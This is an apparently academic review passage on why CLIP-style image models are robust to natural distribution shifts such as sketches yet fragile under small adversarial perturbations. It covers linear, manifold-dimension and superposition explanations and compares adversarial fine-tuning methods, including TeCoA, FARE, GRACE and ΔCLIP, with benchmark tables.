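Natural changes, such as redrawing a photograph as a sketch, alter neighbouring values together rather than independently. Their effect on a linear score depends on the angle between the change and the weights. A change of 100 steps per value in a direction unrelated to the weights typically moves the score by $100\lVert w\rVert_2$, while an attack of only one step per value moves it by $310\lVert w\rVert_2$, about three times as far. Training can also make the score less sensitive to particular natural changes, such as the loss of colour in a sketch, without affecting its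 sensitivity in other directions.

These results are exact for a linear score. CLIP's image encoder is not linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation for small changes. Using the DeepFool attack, which relies on that approximation, the median distance to an error was 0.23 steps for CLIP's ViT-B/16. If the slopes were roughly normally distributed, a change with random signs would need about 71 steps to have the same effect, which is consistent with CLIP's tolerance of random noise of 4 steps.

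Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this linear explanation in 2014. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that it does not explain why multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones. If the score were linear, a single step would find the worst change, so the curvature of real networks must matter too.

An experiment on CLIP also shows an effect of curvature. If CLIP's score were linear, random noise would change it as much for an attacked picture as for a clean one. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that small random noise moved the image vectors of PGD-attacked pictures less than those of clean pictures, and that only stronger noise moved them far. PGD probably moves pictures into a region where the encoder responds weakly to most further changes.

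### From errors in noise to the nearest error

A network's mistakes on noisy pictures can be used to estimate how close its adversarial examples are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and the classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a picture, the distance from the clean picture to the boundary is

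$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary $2.33\sigma$ away. The noise itself, measured as the straight-line distance between the clean and the noisy picture, is about $\sigma\sqrt n=388\sigma$ long. The nearest error is thus 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the factor is 24.

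The factor grows with the number of colour values because almost all the noise runs parallel to the boundary. Only the part perpendicular to the boundary can change the answer, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ however large the picture is.

The same formula implies that a linear classifier would have to tolerate extreme noise to withstand even small attacks. If it labels 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly when the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the boundary is a straight-line distance of $2.33\sigma$ away. With normally distributed weights, an attack can reach that boundary by changing each colour value by $2.33\sigma/310$. For the boundary to be one full step away, $\sigma$ would have to be about 133 steps, half the full colour range. For a budget of 4 steps, $\sigma$ would have to be about 530 steps, twice the full range.

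The formula assumes a flat boundary, but real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks and on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the error PGD found was about as close as the formula predicted from the noise level.

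The formula fits less closely for individual pictures. When the researchers added noise with $\sigma=0.08$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and PGD found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were about 31 away. An attack free to aim for any wrong class found an "indri" error at 0.024, so the nearest error can be much closer than an estimate based on one wrong class suggests.

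Part of the argument holds for any network. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. For a given error rate, the median distance to an error is greatest when the region's boundary is flat. The theorem covers only noisy copies, so for clean pictures the evidence for the relationship comes from the measurements.

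Ford and colleagues studied networks that predate CLIP, and they connected adversarial examples with random noise, not sketches. A model could label every sketch correctly and still make enough errors on noisy images to have adversarial examples close to clean ones. CLIP fits this description fairly well, since its advantage on renditions did not extend to the noisy images in ImageNet-C.

### Perceptual manifolds

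Salvatore and colleagues offer a more global explanation, based on how much of the space of possible pictures a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a concept as the set of all inputs that it confidently assigns to that concept. For an ordinary classifier, this means a probability above 0.9. For CLIP, with image vector $u(x)$ and text vector $v(t)$ both scaled to length one, the manifold of a description $t$ is

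$$\mathrm{PM}(t)=\big\{x\in[0,1]^n : u(x)\cdot v(t)\ge 0.6\big\}.$$

This threshold is very high. Photographs typically reach a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with a short description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25. CLIP's manifold for "cat" therefore excludes typical photographs of cats.

Salvatore and colleagues sampled the manifold by starting from pictures of random noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly from its full range. They followed the gradient to raise the similarity, clipped any value that left the range, and stopped at the threshold. They then computed the covariance matrix of the finished samples and its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, which are the variances along its principal directions. The participation ratio

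$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

is the effective number of directions in which the samples vary. It equals 20 if the variance is spread evenly over 20 directions and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates.

A second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, which become nearly equal in high dimensions. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so it gives only lower bounds on the manifolds' dimension.

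| Network | Colour values | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, manifold | Neighbour estimate, photographs | Neighbour estimate, manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small pictures, "cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, small pictures, "truck" | 3,072 | 11 | 2,652 | 23 | at least 420 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, full size | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
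| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |

The descriptions in the full-size test named scenes such as a bedroom. The researchers also tried a string of random letters, and its manifold had the same dimension as the others, so the result does not depend on what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. All the samples look like noise to people. An optimiser can start from almost any noise picture and make its image vector match almost any text.

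The link to adversarial examples is that a set extending in nearly every direction should pass close to every picture. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a cube with $D$ dimensions and sides of length one. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2,$$

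where $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The coordinates of two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 in mean square. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid is flat, nothing closes that gap. In the other $d$ directions, the ellipsoid covers a length of $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$. With radii chosen to match a standard CIFAR-10 network, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

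A squared distance of 50 is still far too large to explain adversarial examples. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, it changes each by about 33 steps, while attacks on CLIP need one or two. For full-size pictures, the first term alone is less than one step per value only if $d$ is within 14 of 150,528. The ellipsoid shows why higher dimension should bring a class closer, but it cannot be used to predict how close.

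The researchers tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially robust models. Networks with higher robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 had lower-dimensional manifolds. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for a standard network to about 250 for the most robust, which is still 25 times that of the photographs. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from near zero to about 600. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some of their samples looked like the animals. ImageNet classifiers followed the same trend.

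This is a correlation, and CLIP was not among the 18 networks. Training for adversarial robustness could lower the dimension and raise the robust accuracy independently. Salvatore and colleagues' proposal that robustness *requires* low-dimensional manifolds remains a conjecture.

### Does the dimension come from the starting noise?

Every sample began as random noise, which varies in all directions. If the optimiser changed the noise only slightly, the finished samples would have nearly the same participation ratio as the noise, whatever the shape of the manifold.

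Uniform noise in $D$ dimensions has a true participation ratio of $D$, but estimating it from $N$ samples gives about $D/(1+D/N)$. A million samples of pure noise would therefore yield about 3,063 for small pictures and 131,000 for full-size ones. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples and obtained about 3,060 and over 130,000 for the two standard classifiers. These figures nearly match those for unaltered noise, and CLIP's full-size figure is also close. Only CLIP's figure for small pictures, 2,650, shows that optimisation clearly changed the distribution.

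The estimates still contain some information. If a network confidently classifies noise as a cat after only a tiny change, the "cat" region must pass close to almost all noise. But this is a fact about distance, and the participation ratio adds little to it. If the search had started from photographs and changed them by a step or two, the samples would have had about the same participation ratio as the photographs.

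Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search starting from natural pictures, but compared only the distances. Across networks, the distances from natural pictures correlated strongly with those from noise and were slightly shorter. The claim that the manifolds lie close to ordinary pictures therefore holds, at least for the classifiers tested.

An earlier method gives better evidence that class regions have a high dimension. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training photograph of one class and used an optimiser to move it towards another class, changing it only along $d$ random directions. Two flat spaces in general position in a $D$-dimensional space meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$. So if $d$ random directions are just enough to reach the target class, its region has an effective dimension of about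 $D-d$. A theorem by Gordon extends this reasoning to other shapes.

For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072. Changing a photograph of one class along fewer than 72 random directions was therefore enough to make the network assign it to another class with 50% probability. The choice of starting pictures made no difference, so the high dimension is not an artefact of starting from noise. But the method does not limit how far the picture may move, so it does not measure adversarial distance.

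The two studies found opposite relationships between dimension and robustness. In the 2022 experiments, networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to noise, blur and similar corruptions. Training on more images raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. Both results can be right, because the studies measured different kinds of robustness and estimated dimension differently. But they rule out a simple rule that higher-dimensional class regions make a network less robust.

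The figure of about 20 also comes only from photographs, so it does not measure human perception. People can recognise cats in drawings and very noisy pictures too. Leaving these out probably has little effect on the participation ratio. If the photographs' variance were spread evenly over 20 directions, adding random noise with the same total variance would raise the ratio only to about 80.

### Superposition and interference

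The mechanism may be superposition, which occurs when a layer of a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions have to overlap. Crabbé and colleagues found that most CLIP models encode more than ten concepts per direction, which suggests that superposition occurs in CLIP.

Write $v_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $a_i$ for how strongly the picture activates it. The layer's output is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. To read off feature $j$, the network projects this output onto $v_j$ and gets

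$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. An ordinary picture activates few features, and their overlaps with $v_j$ have different signs, so the interference is usually small. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly, each with the sign that pushes the reading in the desired direction.

If 100 features have random directions in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is $1/\sqrt{20}\approx0.22$. An attacker who changes the activations by a vector of length 1, all of it in feature $j$, raises that feature's reading by 1. Spreading a change of the same length over all 100 features, in proportion to their overlap with $v_j$, raises the reading by about $\sqrt{1+99/20}\approx2.4$. The arithmetic is the same as for the pixels, with features in place of colour values.

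*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Superposition increases when fewer features are active at a time, so the researchers could control it through the data. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where pairs of features took opposite directions. Training on attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and superposition, so the effect ran in both directions in these networks.

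Gorton and Lewis suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that ordinary training can be thought of as minimising average interference, while an attacker exploits the worst case.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for a linear network. Let $W$ be the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the vectors that read off the scores of the source and target classes. Among input changes of a given straight-line length, the one that most increases the target's score relative to the source's is

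$$\delta\propto W^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

The proof takes one line, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When class vectors overlap, this change also alters inputs that carry evidence for other classes.

The researchers checked the formula on linear networks. Each input contained one block of numbers per class, and the task was to identify the block with the largest sum. The cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations and the formula's predictions was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with zero for random directions.

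This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which PGD would roughly follow in any linear network, whether or not the class vectors overlap. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly cautions that an attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The controlled comparisons are better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. When they forced one class vector to be perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

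They also trained Vision Transformers on small images with a narrow layer before the final classifier. For every successful attack, they compared the change in the scores of uninvolved classes with the change predicted from the overlaps between class vectors. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and only 0.16 when it had 10. The 0.89 is partly an artefact of using two dimensions, where any shift towards the target class changes the ten scores in much the same pattern. Attacks on the 10-dimensional networks also succeeded, so those networks had weaknesses that overlap between classes hardly explains.

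For larger networks, the evidence is indirect because nobody can yet change superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 classifiers trained for different levels of adversarial robustness, using sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the internal activity of the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18 from 126 to 351.

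A lower reconstruction error could have other causes, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of any. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports more direct evidence against superposition being the main cause of vulnerability everywhere. If it were, adversarial training should consistently reduce superposition. The paper estimates superposition from how evenly a network's activity is spread over the features that sparse autoencoders find, and by this measure adversarial training does not always reduce it. The effect depends on how difficult the task is for the size of the network.

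Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues experimented on CLIP, so applying their account to it is a conjecture. CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 95% to zero at 2/255, even though it only has to separate ten descriptions in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Having too many classes for the final vector to separate therefore cannot be the whole problem. If superposition is responsible, the relevant overlap is probably among features inside the image encoder.

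### Why more natural images need not help

In the earlier tortoise example, the checkerboard pattern $c(x)$ is zero for every unaltered picture. Give it an adjustable weight $a$ beside the outline feature $s(x)$, so that $f(x)=s(x)+a\,c(x)$. For a loss $\ell$ that depends on $y f(x)$, the derivative of the average loss with respect to $a$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell'(y f(x))\,y\,c(x)\big]=0.$$

Training therefore never changes $a$, however many pictures it uses.

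Real pictures contain some of every pattern, but often very little. If a camera adds independent noise of about 2 steps to each colour value, the difference between the average over the white squares and the average over the black ones varies by only about 0.01 steps. An attack that changes each value by one step changes this difference by 2 steps, nearly 200 times as much. A weight that has almost no effect on ordinary pictures can therefore decide the outcome under attack.

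More generally, we can add a term $a\,(p\cdot x)$ to a score, where $p$ is any pattern of length one. If $p\cdot x$ has mean zero and variance $\lambda$ over natural pictures and is uncorrelated with the score's existing errors, the term raises the average squared error by $a^2\lambda$. It also lets the attacker move the score by an extra $a\varepsilon\lVert p\rVert_1$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the term barely raises the training error, however much it helps the attacker.

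Natural pictures have many such low-variance patterns. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The remaining 2,856 directions account for the other 5%.

They proved a result for the extreme case, where all training data lie in a flat subspace. In a two-layer network whose first layer is trained, each update to a neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, however many examples the network sees. As a result, the output can change steeply in directions in which the data never vary. If a large share of directions lies outside the subspace and the network is not too wide, moving any input along a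 single perpendicular direction can flip the network's answer.

Smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights both reduce this sensitivity. The penalty works by shrinking the untrained weights at every step. If leftover starting weights were the whole explanation, common weight penalties should remove much of the problem.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, similarly object that if training fully converges, the perpendicular weights in Melamed and colleagues' setting shrink to zero relative to the rest. Haldar and colleagues therefore assume data made of several clusters, each with a small random offset outside the subspace that carries the meaningful variation. The network learns these offsets because they help identify the training clusters.

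For two-layer networks trained to convergence on such data, they proved that the extra dimensions do not reduce accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The extra dimensions do make attacks easier, because the change per colour value that an attack needs shrinks towards zero as the gap between the number of colour values and the dimension of the meaningful variation grows. This implies that higher resolution without more useful detail makes a classifier easier to attack.

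Together, the two proofs show that a network can be accurate on all natural data and still be easy to attack. But they cover only networks with two layers and two classes, and data with a much simpler shape than photographs. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data manifolds as an open problem. Salvatore and colleagues point to earlier work that found adversarial examples within the data manifold. Directions outside the manifold cannot explain those examples.

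This argument may explain why varied training pictures make CLIP more robust to natural distribution shift but not to adversarial perturbation. Sketches and paintings add variance in the directions in which they differ from photographs, so the loss penalises a network that responds wrongly to those differences. They add very little variance in the finely tuned directions that an attack uses. Applying the argument to CLIP is a conjecture, because none of these studies compared CLIP's sensitivity in directions where its training pictures vary with its sensitivity in directions where they vary little.

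More data could even make some weaknesses worse, because each additional picture in which a non-robust feature predicts the label can strengthen the network's reliance on that feature.

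## Whether the two kinds of robustness have separate causes

The two kinds of robustness may have separate causes, since varied training pictures can explain why CLIP recognises drawings, and its sensitivity to patterns that barely occur in natural pictures can explain why small perturbations fool it. But other explanations fit the same facts. Both kinds could depend on whether the training data covered the test condition, or a network might have to lose some of one kind to gain the other. Several groups have trained CLIP models to resist attacks, and those models' accuracy on drawings and unusual photographs helps distinguish these explanations.

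### Three hypotheses

If the causes are separate, variety in the training images produces natural robustness and training against attacks produces adversarial robustness. Adversarial training should then leave CLIP's accuracy on renditions roughly unchanged, and a single network should be able to have both kinds of robustness.

Under the coverage hypothesis, both kinds of robustness have the same cause, because a network handles the conditions its training data covered and few others. CLIP's training data included many drawings but practically no adversarial perturbations, so adding perturbed pictures should help with perturbations much as adding drawings helps with drawings. The strict form of the hypothesis also implies that training on perturbed photographs gives little protection against perturbations of drawings.

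Under the trade-off hypothesis, increasing a network's adversarial robustness reduces its natural robustness, or the other way round. A fair test has to compare networks that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, because adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy.

### Adversarially trained ImageNet models

Adversarially trained ImageNet models mostly show the reverse of CLIP's pattern. They keep part of their accuracy under attack but gain little or nothing on natural shifts. The network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did worse on renditions than an ordinary ResNet-50, though a network with special denoising layers was an exception.

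*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets. Ten were trained against l-infinity attacks and ten against l2 attacks, which limit the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture. On the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, all 20 kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy as ordinary ResNets. On ObjectNet, they kept a smaller share than ordinary ResNets did.

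Some of the accuracy that adversarially trained networks lose on ObjectNet could come from their lower ordinary accuracy alone. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training made these networks less robust on ObjectNet even after allowing for that difference. But they compare the share of ImageNet accuracy that each network keeps on ObjectNet, and weaker standard models also keep a smaller share. On ImageNetV2, for example, the line found by Recht and colleagues predicts that a standard model with 76% ImageNet accuracy keeps 84% of it, while one with 60% keeps 77%.

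There is reason to expect adversarial robustness to be linked more closely to noise robustness than to robustness to new viewpoints. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that resistance to small l2 perturbations guarantees some resistance to random noise. No such guarantee exists for most natural shifts, because the distance measures used in attacks do not match the ways natural images differ.

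*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 706 models and found an almost perfectly linear relationship between robust accuracy on ordinary data and robust accuracy under natural shift. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) had already found a similar correlation on variants of CIFAR-10. *OODRobustBench* predicts from this trend that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robust accuracy under shift. The trend resembles the baseline for ordinary accuracy, which most standard models follow but CLIP does not.

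We cannot tell which hypothesis is right by comparing CLIP with these networks, because they also differ in training images, size and loss. Adversarial training of CLIP itself provides better evidence.

### Fine-tuning CLIP against attacks

Mao and colleagues proposed the first such method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. It keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder $\phi$ on ImageNet pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

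$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p_{y_i}(x_i+\delta).$$

Here $p_{y_i}$ is the probability of the correct class description, and PGD finds the perturbation at each step.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this loss takes account only of the 1,000 ImageNet descriptions and can distort the vectors of pictures that show other things. Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text:

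$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and both outputs are the vectors before scaling to length one. The new encoder thus learns to give an attacked picture the vector that the old encoder gave the clean one. They prove that the cosine similarity to any description changes by at most $2/\|\phi_0(x)\|_2$ times the distance between the two vectors. If the original vector has length 10 and the new one lies within 0.05 of it, no similarity changes by more than 0.01. The tortoise in the earlier example then keeps its lead over the sea turtle, because that lead was 0.03.

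Both methods used ten PGD steps per image and only two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows percent accuracy for ViT-L/14, first on unaltered images and then under attack at 4/255. The number after each method is the perturbation budget used in its training.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-R, attacked | ImageNet-Sketch, attacked |
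|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 87.9 | 59.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 16.6 | 25.6 | 22.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 54.2 | 44.3 | 41.9 | 34.2 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |

CLIP keeps most of its accuracy on renditions after adversarial fine-tuning. CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA at 4/255 has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the ResNet-101 that CLIP's developers used for comparison, but it labels 74.3% of ImageNet-R correctly, against the ResNet's 37.7%. It keeps nearly three quarters of CLIP's lead over the ResNet on ImageNet-R and more than four fifths on ImageNet-Sketch. FARE is more accurate than TeCoA on unaltered renditions but somewhat less accurate under attack.

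The protection also carries over from photographs to drawings. ImageNet contains very few drawings, so both methods fine-tuned CLIP almost entirely on perturbed photographs. Yet under attack, TeCoA at 4/255 keeps 59% of its accuracy on ImageNet, 56% on ImageNet-R and 63% on ImageNet-Sketch. FARE keeps 47%, 51% and 54%. These results are hard to reconcile with strict coverage, which implies that attacked drawings need their own training examples, but they fit separate causes well. CLIP learned to recognise drawings in its original training, and the adversarial fine-tuning made its responses to both drawings and photographs more stable.

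Transfer to unfamiliar classes is much weaker. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to name a car's model, TeCoA at 4/255 falls from 37.9% to 8.4% under attack, keeping only 22% of its accuracy. Part of this drop may occur because car models look alike, so a smaller change to the image vector is enough to change the prediction.

Results on unusual photographs are much worse than those on renditions. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the same fine-tuned models on ImageNet-A without any attack. The original CLIP scored 70.8%, FARE at 4/255 scored 23.7% and TeCoA scored 19.8%. On ObjectNet, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 43.9% for FARE and 39.6% for TeCoA, which keeps only about a fifth of CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone makes the models overfit to it. If so, the choice of fine-tuning images caused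 the drop, and the two kinds of robustness need not trade off against each other.

### The cost of fine-tuning without attacks

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet also reduces CLIP's natural robustness, so comparing a model only before and after adversarial fine-tuning can overstate the loss the attacks cause. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) add the missing control by fine-tuning the smaller ViT-B/32 both with and without attacks. They also introduce a method called GRACE.

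GRACE freezes CLIP's original weights and trains only small added matrices, so the network cannot change much. During training, it perturbs these matrices as well as the pixels, which favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It also penalises the volume spanned by three vectors for each picture: one from the clean picture, one from the attacked picture and one from the network with perturbed weights. Accuracy is in percent, and the last two columns are for attacks at 4/255.

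| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-R, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.4 | 68.8 | 41.4 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 52.5 | 44.5 | 25.9 | 5.1 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| FARE | 47.4 | 47.8 | 28.6 | 6.0 | 13.9 | 17.1 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 58.5 | 42.1 | 20.0 | 25.4 | 23.4 |

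GRACE loses about 10 points on ImageNet-R compared with the original CLIP, but ordinary fine-tuning loses 8 points without giving any protection against adversarial perturbation. The two fine-tuned networks have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, so comparing them is a fair test of the trade-off hypothesis. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, GRACE is 2.3 points lower on ImageNet-R, 1.2 lower on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.5 lower on ImageNet-A, but its robust accuracy on ImageNet is 25 points higher. This comparison shows a small trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

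GRACE makes CLIP more robust to adversarial attack but less robust to natural shift, and it loses natural robustness mostly for the same reason ordinary fine-tuning does. Chopra and colleagues present it as raising ImageNet accuracy and adversarial accuracy while holding accuracy under shift at 57.0%, against 57.4% for the original CLIP. However, the 57.0% averages the shifted ImageNet sets with eight other datasets, including ones of flowers and aircraft, which hides the loss on ImageNet-R. The adversarial average also includes accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-A pictures, which is why the undefended CLIP gets 8.8% on it despite scoring zero under attack.

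ImageNet accuracy barely fell with GRACE, which is unusual for adversarial training and deserves a test by another group. GRACE was also tested against only the first of the two attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues ran, so a stronger attack might lower its robust accuracy.

TeCoA's heavy losses seem to come partly from how freely it changes the weights. When Chopra and colleagues restricted TeCoA to small add-on matrices like GRACE's, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.0%. They attribute the loss of general ability to distance from the original weights, but distance alone cannot explain it. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights nearly as far as TeCoA did (38% of their original size, compared with 47%), yet it lost only 2 points on average over the eight other datasets, where TeCoA lost 21.

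### Captions in adversarial fine-tuning

Captions might help with adversarial robustness even though they added little to natural robustness in Fang and colleagues' experiments. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen tested this in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) by adding a text loss to FARE. One version compares each attacked picture with ImageNet's class descriptions. The other uses CLIP's contrastive loss to compare it with captions of about 50 words that another model wrote for the ImageNet pictures. The experiments used a ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

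Robust accuracy on ImageNet-R was 20.9% with FARE alone, 22.8% with labels and 25.2% with captions. On ImageNet-Sketch, it was 14.0%, 16.9% and 17.6%, respectively. Accuracy on unattacked ImageNet-R images stayed at 57% in all three cases, so captions added some adversarial robustness without reducing natural robustness. Each robust accuracy figure comes from at most 1,000 images, so the differences between labels and captions on these two datasets could be due to chance. Averaged over 16 datasets, robust accuracy was 22.4% with FARE alone, 23.3% with labels and 25.8% with captions.

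With the larger ViT-L/14, the ranking on average robust accuracy reverses, and FARE scores 25.5% against 24.7% for the caption method. The reversal is due to one dataset, PCAM, which contains two classes of tissue images. FARE scores 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, which suggests that it always gives the same answer. Without PCAM, the caption method leads by 24.3% to 23.5%, so its advantage on the larger network is at most about one percentage point.

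Waseda and colleagues also removed parts of the captions and concluded that adjectives, adverbs and word order all contribute to robustness. Their results do not separate these effects well. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered average robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%, but keeping only the nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs, lowered it only to 25.6%.

FARE is stronger evidence on the role of language because it achieves considerable adversarial robustness with a loss that uses no text and applies to any image encoder. Neither kind of robustness seems to depend on captions, as long as the network trains on suitable images.

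### Adversarial training from the start

If fine-tuning on ImageNet causes much of the damage, adversarial training on varied web pictures should avoid it. *Double Visual Defense* describes a model trained this way, called ΔCLIP. Its image encoder, a large Vision Transformer (ViT-H/14), was trained on DataComp-1B, an open collection of captioned web pictures. For each batch, PGD perturbed the pictures to maximize CLIP's contrastive loss, and the encoder learned to match the perturbed pictures to their captions. The text encoder had already been trained on clean data and stayed fixed.

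The main difficulty is that adversarial training often takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, because every PGD step needs its own pass through the network. The researchers saved computation by starting with images 112 pixels wide and only two PGD steps. ΔCLIP was trained on 5.1 billion samples this way, then 0.5 billion at 224 pixels with three steps, and 0.1 billion at 336 pixels with four. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last.

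The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at the same picture size and with a ViT-L/14 that trained on LAION. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6 | 89.1 | 61.0 | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION | 72.8 | 84.9 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 46.5 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 46.1 |
| TeCoA, attacked at 4/255 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 34.3 | 13.1 | 3.0 |
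| ΔCLIP, attacked at 4/255 | 60.0 | 81.5 | 57.4 | 42.9 | 21.6 |

ΔCLIP labels 81.5% of attacked renditions correctly, more than twice the standard ResNet-101's score on unaltered ones. On unaltered pictures, it matches or beats the LAION model on four of the five datasets and trails it by 0.4 points on ImageNet-A. One network can therefore be highly robust to both natural shift and adversarial perturbation, which rules out a strong trade-off between the two.

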